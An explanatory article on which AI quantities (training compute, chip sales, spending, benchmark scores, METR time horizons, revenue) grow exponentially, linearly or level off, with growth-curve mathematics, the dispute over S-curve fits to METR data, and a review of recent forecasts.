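# Which AI Quantities Grow Exponentially and Which Level Off

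## Growth curves, doubling times and the quantities measured

Since about 2020, the resources that go into artificial intelligence (AI), the abilities of AI systems and the number of people who use them have all increased quickly. Writers often describe this by saying that AI is growing exponentially, which in mathematics means growing with a constant doubling time. Computing power, spending, the efficiency of training methods, test scores, users, revenue and economic output each have their own unit and growth curve. Some have kept a nearly constant doubling time for years, some rise in a straight line, and some have reached a maximum. The claim of exponential growth therefore has to be judged separately for each quantity, with attention to exactly what was counted.

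AI models are computer programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines training as the process by which a model learns, and inference as the process by which it applies what it learned to generate an output. Researchers often measure compute, short for computational resources, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A benchmark is a standardized test that scores AI systems on a fixed set of tasks.

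### Four kinds of growth

Let y be the quantity and t the time in years. We can describe how fast y changes by its increase, dy/dt (in chips or dollars a year, for example), or by its growth rate, which is the increase divided by y. The curves differ in whether and how their growth rates change.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, dy/dt = k. Its growth rate, k/y, falls as y rises. Adding 10 doubles a quantity of 10 but increases a quantity of 100 by only a tenth.

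In exponential growth, a quantity y increases in proportion to its current level (dy/dt = ry, where the growth rate r is constant), so it takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 1,000 to 2,000. The usual example is Moore's law, by which the computing power on a chip doubles about every two years. Bengio and colleagues say it has held for five decades, which is about 25 doublings, or a factor of about 33 million. Exponential growth can also be slow. A savings account at 2% interest takes 35 years to double.

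Logistic growth slows as it approaches a ceiling, K. In *The Logistic Equation*, Strang and Herman write the rule as dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K), so the growth rate relative to y is r(1 − y/K). At 1% of the ceiling, this rate is 99% of r, and the curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential. At half the ceiling, the rate is half of r and the yearly increase is largest. Near K, growth almost stops, so a doubling time measured far below the ceiling is a poor guide to growth close to it. In their worked example, Kentucky has 900,000 white-tailed deer and room for 1,072,764, and the population doubles every three years when food is plentiful. At that doubling time there would be 1.8 million deer after three years, but the logistic equation gives 978,830.

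In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is proportional to the level, so dy/dt = ay² for some constant a. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date, t*. Ten years before t*, the next doubling takes five years and the one after it takes two and a half. No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must fail before t*, but it can't be used to predict when.

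Exponential growth, in which a quantity y increases at a rate proportional to y, is a borderline case. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) tabulates how y grows under many different rules. If the rate is proportional to y^0.999, y grows like t^1000, which any exponential eventually overtakes. If the rate is proportional to y^1.001, y goes to infinity in finite time. A rate of y log y gives growth between the exponential and the hyperbola, with a doubling time that shrinks forever while y stays finite at every time. Growth is called "superexponential" whenever its doubling time gets shorter, so a superexponential trend does not by itself imply that the quantity will go to infinity in finite time. DNA sequencing improved superexponentially between 2000 and 2020, according to Bengio and colleagues, as new sequencing methods replaced old ones.

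Economists have a reason to take hyperbolic curves seriously. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments, starting from growth models with increasing returns to scale, in which doubling every input more than doubles the output. These models typically predict superexponential growth if the workforce can also expand quickly, which depends on whether AI can substitute for human labor.

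| Curve | Level at time t | Growth rate | On an ordinary axis | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y₀ + kt | k/y, falling | Straight line | Rises, ever more gently |
| Exponential | y₀e^(rt) | r, constant | J-shape | Straight line |
| Logistic | y₀Ke^(rt) / (K − y₀ + y₀e^(rt)) | r(1 − y/K), falling to zero | S-shape | Almost straight, then bends over to flat |
| Hyperbolic | 1 / (a(t* − t)) | ay, rising | Nearly flat, then nearly vertical | Bends upward |

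Here y₀ is the starting level. Equal distances represent equal amounts on an ordinary axis but equal multiples on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The slope of a curve on a logarithmic axis is its growth rate, which is enough to calculate the last column.

An exponential drawn on linear axes seems to crawl along and then suddenly take off. The apparent bend comes from the chart's scale, not from any event at that date, and extending the chart by five years moves it to the right. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) makes the same point about hyperbolic curves, whose growth rate rises steadily, with no date that separates slow growth from fast.

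### Converting between growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

The growth factor, g, is how many times larger a quantity becomes in a year. After T years of steady growth, the quantity has multiplied by g^T. Setting g^T = 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time, T = ln 2 / ln g years, or 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so the quantity grows by log₁₀ g OOMs per year.

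According to the *Trends in AI* dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. The doubling time is therefore 12 × ln 2 / ln 5 = 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. Since the base-ten logarithm of 5 is 0.7, the same rate is 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. A doubling time of *m* months converts to annual growth of 2^(12/*m*), so doubling every 9 months is about 2.5× a year.

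When one quantity is the product of two others, its growth factor is the product of theirs. The compute used in a training run equals the money spent on it times the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5× a year and that AI chip performance per dollar rises 1.49× a year. The product is 5.2×, close to the 5× annual growth in training compute shown on the same dashboard, though the series cover different years and the match is partly luck. If growth is measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, the two rates are added instead of multiplied.

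Small errors in an annual growth rate compound. Growth of 5× per year multiplies a quantity by 3,125 over five years, while growth of 4× per year multiplies it by 1,024. Confusing the two rates would therefore make an ordinary five-year forecast wrong by about a factor of three.

Percentages can also mislead. Growth of 49% a year is a growth factor of 1.49, and growth of 300% is a growth factor of 4, not 3. The r in the formulas is a continuous rate, which differs from the percentage increase over a year. For the Kentucky deer, Strang and Herman get r = 0.2311 and call it 23.11% a year, but a herd that doubles in three years is 26% larger after one, because the new deer also breed. The difference hardly matters at that growth rate, but for a quantity that grows 5× a year, r is 161% and the yearly increase is 400%.

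### Stocks and flows, levels and growth rates

A stock is an amount at one moment, such as all the AI chips in the world on December 31. A flow is an amount per period, such as the chips that manufacturers sell in a quarter. The usual unit for both chip quantities is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

Nobody can count the world's AI chips directly, so the stock is estimated by adding up past sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, and arrived at a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100e. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because chips take time to install. About 16 million H100e were in operation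 on that date if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

The stock of compute roughly tripled during 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. When a flow keeps growing by the same factor, the stock's growth factor approaches that number, so confusing the two does little harm. The difference matters more when the flow's growth slows. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e, about 13 million of those were added that year. If the world then kept adding 13 million every year and retired nothing, sales would not grow, but the stock would still reach 33 million, then 46 million, then 59 million, nearly tripling again in three years. Epoch AI makes the same argument about spending on compute, which could go flat while the stock kept growing for years.

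Level and growth rate are just as easy to confuse. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If sales started at 100, a 6× year would bring them to 600, a gain of 500, and a 2.5× year would then bring them to 1,500, a gain of 900. Growth can therefore more than halve while the industry adds more computing power than ever.

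### Measures with a ceiling

A percentage score on a benchmark cannot go above 100, so it cannot keep growing exponentially. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines four charts that Ethan Mollick, a management professor, offered in early 2026 as evidence of exponential improvement. One chart compared AI systems with human experts on work tasks. The exponential curve fitted to its scores had a doubling time of 237 days. It stood at 87% on March 5 and would have passed 100% around April 21. The essay argues that an S-curve fits such data better and concludes that the charts count against exponential improvement in AI.

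The first half of that claim is right. The charts don't support the second half, because the 100% limit is a property of the test. A student who gets every question right can't score any higher on that exam but may still be learning as fast as ever.

Strang and Herman show that if y follows a logistic curve with upper limit K, then y/(K − y) grows exponentially. For a test score, this is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that improves from 90% to 99% gains nine percentage points, while its ratio rises from 9 to 99. The same results can therefore level off in one measure and grow exponentially in another, and the curve's shape doesn't determine which measure should be called "ability".

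### What people count

The quantities behind claims about AI growth fall into six families.

Compute is measured in FLOP for a single training run, in H100 equivalents (H100e) for chips, and in gigawatts for data center power. It has no ceiling in principle, but the supply of chips, electricity and money limits it. The growth factor depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* shows OpenAI's chip fleet tripling yearly in gigawatts, from 0.2 at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, but quadrupling yearly in H100e, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

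Spending is a flow of dollars, mostly capital expenditure (capex) on data centers and the chips inside them. It can't exceed the size of the economy. Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it then doubled every year, it would exceed today's world output within seven years.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and its growth is expressed as a multiple, such as 3× a year. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored higher on a range of benchmarks. Efficiency gains must have a limit because the compute needed cannot fall to zero, but nobody knows how far off that limit is.

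Capability scores include percentages, points on an index and the length of tasks a model can complete. Of these, only percentages have a fixed ceiling. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since reasoning models (those that work through intermediate steps before they answer) appeared in September 2024. How much capability a point represents depends on how the index's makers built the scale.

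Deployment covers the number of users, the share of firms that have adopted AI, and revenue. The number of users can't exceed the world's population, and the share of firms can't exceed 100%. Revenue is the amount of money earned over a period, and companies tend to annualize it by multiplying the latest month's figure by 12 or the latest quarter's by four.

Measures of economic impact include output per hour worked, employment and gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year. Output has no fixed maximum, but a share of jobs cannot exceed 100%. Economists discuss growth of 2.5% a year, which doubles output in 28 years, while people who study compute discuss growth of 2.5× a year.

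### Questions to ask of a growth claim

On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* published the headline "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months". The headline is accurate, but interpreting it still requires asking five questions.

1. Which quantity is it? The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. It is not the compute in a training run, which doubles in 5.2 months.
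2. In what unit? Computing power, which is not the same as a number of chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026 the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips, Epoch AI estimates, and twice the computing power, because the newer chips are stronger.
3. Over what period? Since 2024, which leaves out the 6× surge of 2023. Short periods are the most treacherous. The annualized revenue of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and a tripling every quarter would mean about 80× a year, a pace that Epoch AI called "almost certainly not sustainable".
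4. Is it a stock or a flow? A flow. The word "new" in the headline is easy to skip, and a reader who skips it will think that the world's whole stock of AI chips doubles every nine months.
5. What is the ceiling? Computing power has none of its own, but buyers pay for it in dollars. If their spending stopped rising, sales of computing power could grow only as fast as chips improve per dollar, which at the recent 1.49× a year means a doubling every 21 months instead of every nine.

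## How to test whether a curve is bending

Percentages and user counts have known ceilings, but most of the quantities in arguments about AI do not, so people try to estimate the ceiling from the curve itself by looking for the point where growth starts to slow. This works badly, and worst early on, when a forecast would be most useful.

### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

A logistic curve grows at the rate r(1 − y/K), where r is the initial growth rate, y is the quantity and K is its ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, it therefore grows 10% slower than it did at the start. If its doubling time was 4 months at the start, it is now 4.4 months at the current rate. Going from 5% to 10% of the ceiling takes 4.3 months, from 10% to 20% takes 4.7, from 20% to 40% takes 5.7, and from 40% to 80% takes 10.3. Only the last doubling is clearly slower than the ones before it, and by then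 the quantity is too close to its ceiling to double again.

Real data are usually too noisy to show a doubling time lengthening from 4.0 months to 4.4. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though it covered the same years and mostly the same models. The uncertainty interval around the new estimate runs from 107 to 161 days. A 10% slowdown in growth would raise the doubling time to 146 days, which is still within that interval.

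Even a year of waiting may not show whether a curve is bending. Suppose a quantity stands at a tenth of its ceiling and a forecaster extrapolates the four-month doubling. After a year, the forecast is 8 times the starting level, while the logistic curve has reached 4.7 times, a shortfall of 41%. Measurement uncertainty can be larger than that. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so the true value could easily have been 47% lower than the estimate.

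The slope of the trend is better known than any single point on it, because all the models take the same tasks and many errors shift their results together. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Errors that grow with task length are more dangerous because they bend the curve. For example, the doubling time could be wrong if stronger experts did METR's harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

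Estimating the ceiling is harder still. Suppose a quantity is measured twice, one doubling time apart, and the first measurement is 1. Under exponential growth, the second should be 2. If it is slightly lower, a logistic curve with the same r can be drawn through both points. Since y/(K − y) must double over the interval, the ceiling is K = y₂/(2 − y₂), where y₂ is the second measurement.

| Second measurement | Shortfall | Fitted ceiling, as a multiple of the second measurement |
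|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | None | No ceiling |
| 1.98 | 1% | 50 |
| 1.90 | 5% | 10 |
| 1.80 | 10% | 5 |
| 1.60 | 20% | 2.5 |

A 20% shortfall can come from the statistics alone. METR (2026) reported in March that it had fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and affected those of earlier models less. More data points make the estimate of the ceiling steadier, but the early ones contain almost no information about it, so the estimate still depends mostly on the last few.

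### The dispute over METR's time horizons

METR had fitted an exponential, doubling every seven months, to the horizons of the leading models from 2019 to 2025. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve (sigmoid) to the same horizons, using 15 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The inflection point, where the curve is steepest, was June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading models on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must be near three and a half hours.

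Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but much of that gap comes from how they measure error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fit the horizon itself. On that scale, predicting 4 minutes for a 2-minute model adds 4 to the squared error, while predicting 320 minutes for a 160-minute model adds 25,600. A few recent models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and their horizons are the most uncertain. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and both errors are calculated on the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

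Their second model is more interesting, because it gives a reason for a slowdown:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is the ability a model has without reasoning step by step, "reasoning" is the ability that later training adds, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each ability follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. In the fit, the inflection point is November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then levels off.

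Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about why such a product can look exponential. It covers k technologies, each on an S-curve, whose inflection points come one after another. While all of them are far below their ceilings, each grows like e^x, where x is time, so the product grows like e^(kx). When the first levels off, the remaining factors keep the product growing, and it stops only after the last has passed its inflection point. Progress can therefore stay exponential even though each technology eventually levels off, as long as new ones keep arriving.

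In the theorem's simplified version, though, the growth rate can only fall, whereas in METR's data it rose. On the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period and 109 days since 2024. Their fitted model can produce a speed-up because its reasoning term takes effect partway through the period. The forecast then depends on whether something else with as large an effect will follow, which they leave to experts in the field to judge.

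The paper calls continued exponential growth plausible. Its later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. But the abstract still says that the paper does not offer a rigorous forecast, and it calls for better ways to evaluate such forecasts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls a logistic (S-shaped) curve a poor fit because METR has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). That is correct, but it only justifies distrusting any particular estimate of the ceiling and doesn't show that there is no ceiling. The absence of slowing is weak evidence against a logistic curve, since the left side of one would show no slowing either.

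Two models not among the paper's 15 have exceeded the ceiling of three and a half hours implied by the single sigmoid. METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and on February 20, 2026, two weeks after the preprint, it added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 was enormous, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even its lower end is above the ceiling, and so are the estimates from METR's own stress tests. Leaving out the public tasks, which a model could have seen in training, gives 7 hours 11 minutes, and ignoring failures on very short tasks gives 9 hours. The raw results also support a horizon above the ceiling. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counted 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the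 time.

The old exponential also fit poorly. At one doubling every seven months, going from Opus 4.5's five hours to twelve would have taken almost nine months. Anthropic released the twelve-hour model two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so if anything the curve had bent upward.

The two-part model is harder to judge because it doesn't diverge from METR's exponential until July 2026. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new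 evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

That counts against a general plateau in mid-2026, but it cannot rule out a later one. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to the horizons of models up to GPT-5.2: an exponential, two kinds of faster growth, and an S-curve. All four fit about equally well. On average, the exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the fastest curve in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never reaches it. The same analysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, but the data barely changed the initial guess for that date.

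Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the choice of series. At 80% success, extrapolating METR's chart gives a time horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. Four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that one curve has the same shape as another.

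### Comparing eight curves on data they have not seen

A curve with enough parameters will fit almost any past data. A more useful test is to hide part of the data, fit the curve to the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden part. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applied this test to four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

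Epoch AI fitted the same eight candidate curves to each measure. The slowest is a single straight line. The next two are a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a line that may break once. The other five curve upward. From slowest to fastest, they are a line that steepens only with the logarithm of time, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. Because the curves are fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means that the horizon itself is growing exponentially, and an exponential means that its growth rate is growing exponentially.

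The test then moved through the data in order, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For the time horizon, Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to models released up to January 2024, used them to predict the time horizons of later models, and recorded the errors. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main score was the error over the six months after each cutoff, a period fixed in advance. To see how much the ranking depended on a few points, Epoch AI dropped observations and reran the test. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best performers. The conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, including one meant to stop frequent releases from looking like fast progress.

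Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. Across those three, the pair of separate lines predicted best. It jumps when reasoning models arrive and then rises two to three times as steeply as before. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so the data are not enough to determine a precise growth rate or to distinguish a single step up from steady acceleration. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up, and one straight line predicted it best.

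Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because developers have not aimed their recent training at tasks with so few attempts and no tools. It also notes that the WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. Progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check. "Reasoning" is a loose label, because developers also began to use more compute on each answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

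None of the eight curves has a ceiling. The broken line and the separate lines could have turned downward, so the comparison had some power to detect a slowdown, but it was mainly meant to look for acceleration. Like Ge and colleagues, Epoch AI treats reasoning as a separate boost on top of older progress. But Epoch AI's line for reasoning models keeps rising, while Ge and colleagues treat that rise as the early part of an S-curve, and predictions six months ahead can hardly distinguish the two.

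### Lindy's law, when the mechanism is unknown

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that forecasters who have no idea why a trend exists use Lindy's law and expect it to last about as long again as it already has. For example, someone who finds a sign saying that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago should expect the next eruption fairly soon. If the sign says 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the hour would be an extraordinary coincidence.

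Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within another two years at 22%. This assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life, so the share of its life already past is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the trend to last more than nine years in total, the seven years so far must be less than 7/9 of its life, and the chance of that is 7/9, or 78%. The chance that it ends within two years is therefore 2/9, or 22%. In general, a trend of age a ends within s more years with probability s/(a + s). Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. Alexander admits to not knowing what the random-moment assumption means for AI.

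The forecast depends a good deal on the exponent. With an exponent of 1, the median is seven more years, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. Alexander states the law in terms of the average. For the average to be seven more years, the exponent must be 2, which raises the chance of the trend ending within two years to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

The starting date matters just as much. If the relevant trend is the faster one that began with reasoning models in September 2024, it was about two and a quarter years old in December 2026, and the formula gives 47%. Tracing the trend back 14 years gives 12.5%. Because an "end" here means any change of shape, including a speed-up, even a correct 22% would overstate the chance of a plateau. People also tend to ask how long a trend will last once it has become remarkable, so they aren't asking at a random moment. The law is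 a poor source of precise probabilities, but it is still useful against a forecaster who says, without giving a reason, that the bend is happening now.

### Plateaus called too early, and one called correctly

Forecasters have repeatedly predicted a plateau in solar power without a good reason, and been wrong. A chart by A. E. Hoekstra, which Alexander reproduces, compares successive editions of a standard energy forecast with actual deployment. Each year the forecasters saw a large addition of solar power and predicted that additions would level off, but deployment kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations has made a similar mistake with falling birth rates, repeatedly predicting that a steady decline was about to flatten out. Alexander adds that the decline may at last have flattened in South Korea, though that would not make the earlier forecasts right.

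The airspeed record leveled off only after rising through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to jets. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and then the next replaced it. Alexander writes that the last of them, the ramjet, topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and that nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. An engineer who worked out that limit and an economist who saw that no buyer was coming could together have predicted the plateau. But a forecaster who declared the record finished just because propellers had reached their limit would have been wrong.

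Some forecasts about AI start from a mechanism. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimated that the time horizon was growing about 10× a year, up from about 3× before 2024, and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. A developer can raise a 5% share tenfold, but a 50% share can at most double, and after that spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The forecast could fail if, for example, the share was larger than assumed or other methods take over, and people can check for both.

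### How recent forecasts turned out

Over the 18 months to October 2026, forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a range of predictions, including some of Todd's own.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
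| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though without formal validation when Todd wrote |

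Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Although many forecasts were too low, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for 2026 revenue may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

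Todd attributes the early misses to uncertainty about whether the trend was bending. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older one, and Todd often picked a number halfway between. This was a sensible hedge, but neither trend would have produced that number. Another mistake came from judging changes in percentage points, when on a logarithmic scale a jump from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

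These misses are not independent, because one continuing trend explains several of them and they cover a single period of unusually fast progress. Forecasters did better on a different set of questions, from a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 that Epoch AI scored. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were too low by about 13 points on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and by 20 on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Forecasts can therefore be close over one year and still be far too low over two.

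### A procedure

The first step is to identify the mechanism behind the curve and what would have to keep happening for the curve to continue. For METR's time horizon, developers have to keep finding tasks that a computer can check and keep paying for training on them. If nobody can name a mechanism, Lindy's law is a fallback, and it is worth trying two or three starting dates to see how much the answer changes.

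The next step is to look beyond the plotted data for a possible ceiling, which could be a budget, a population, a physical limit or the test itself. Old and new measurements need to be kept separate. METR's earlier tasks stopped giving reliable readings above 16 hours, so a flat stretch beyond that point would have reflected the limits of the tasks more than those of the models.

The next step is to fit several curves, including one that levels off, to all the data except the most recent year, and compare how well each predicts that year. A logarithmic scale is appropriate for both the fitting and the comparison if errors in the data are proportional to the level, as they roughly are for time horizons. If a bend appears only on one scale, or vanishes when a single AI model is removed from the data, it is too early to conclude that the curve is bending.

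The last step is to report the range across every curve that has not been ruled out, and the assumption that explains the difference between its two ends. The curves fitted to models up to GPT-5.2 give average dates from November 2027 to September 2028 for reaching a one-month horizon if growth continues, but the horizon will probably never reach one month if growth follows the S-curve.

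## Computing power: training runs, chip sales and installed stock

"Compute" can mean the arithmetic in one training run, the chips that manufacturers sell in a quarter, or all the chips that exist. Each has been growing exponentially, but at different rates. The estimates below all come from Epoch AI.

| Series | Growth factor | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in a frontier language model's training run | 5× | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |
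| OpenAI's computing power | 4× | 6 months | 2023–2025 |
| Computing power of the largest data center | 3.3× | 7 months | Since August 2024 |
| World's stock of AI computing power | 3× | 7.6 months | 2025 |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Electrical power of the largest data center | 2.3× | 10 months | Since mid-2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months | Since 2023 |

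Training runs have been growing much faster than the supply of chips. If the stock of chips grew as fast as sales, the share needed for the largest run would double every year, so a share of 1% today would become 32% in five years. Training runs can outgrow the supply by lasting longer or by using a larger share of the chips, but neither can go on forever.

### What makes training runs grow

OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Training compute grew 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in just over five years, or 4.2× a year. This is below the 5× trend partly because GPT-3 is a high starting point, with nearly three times the compute of any other model from 2020. The 5× trend depends less on any single model because it uses the five largest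 at each date. Epoch AI gives it a 90% range of 4× to 6×. Growth was nearly as fast before 2020. For notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI's regression gives 4.7× a year, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1×.

The estimate of 5× growth a year since 2020 is based mostly on data from 2020 to early 2025. The trend is much less certain after that, because the leading companies no longer disclose enough to estimate their training compute. In Epoch AI's list, which runs to September 2025, the largest model released after Grok 4 is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with only 3% of Grok 4's compute. This isn't evidence of a collapse, because most of the later models on the list have published weights, and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, is missing. If the largest runs had kept growing 5× a year after Grok 4, they would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but outsiders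 can't check whether they did.

Longer training runs account for part of the 3.5× annual rise in training costs, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have lengthened by 1.4× a year since 2020. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves 2.5× annual growth in the value of the chips in use at one time. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, so training compute should grow by 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.49 = 5.2× a year, close to the measured 5×.

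Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a training run has grown 1.69× a year, their speed 1.41× and the length of the run 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 41% of the growth, run length for 33% and chip speed for 27%. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6× a year, somewhat less than the 4.2× growth in training compute measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one of the three factors.

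Performance per dollar has been the least steady factor. According to Epoch AI, it rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average growth of 49% a year has a 90% range of 36% to 66% and is based on only 12 quarters, with one major change of chip generation. Epoch AI has used lower figures elsewhere, from 30% to 35% a year. After five years, a dollar would buy 3.7 times as much computing power at 30% annual growth and 7.3 times as much at 49%.

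### Why runs should stop getting longer

If a developer wants to finish a model by a fixed date and can't change the chips or algorithms during training, starting earlier gives a longer run with worse technology. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, so a month of training accomplishes 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as much if the run starts a year later. The total accomplished by a run of L years is then proportional to L × 4.05^(−L), which is largest when L = 1/ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

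Given the uncertainty in both rates, Epoch AI puts the limit between 6.1 and 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening by 1.4× a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be from August 2025 to September 2029.

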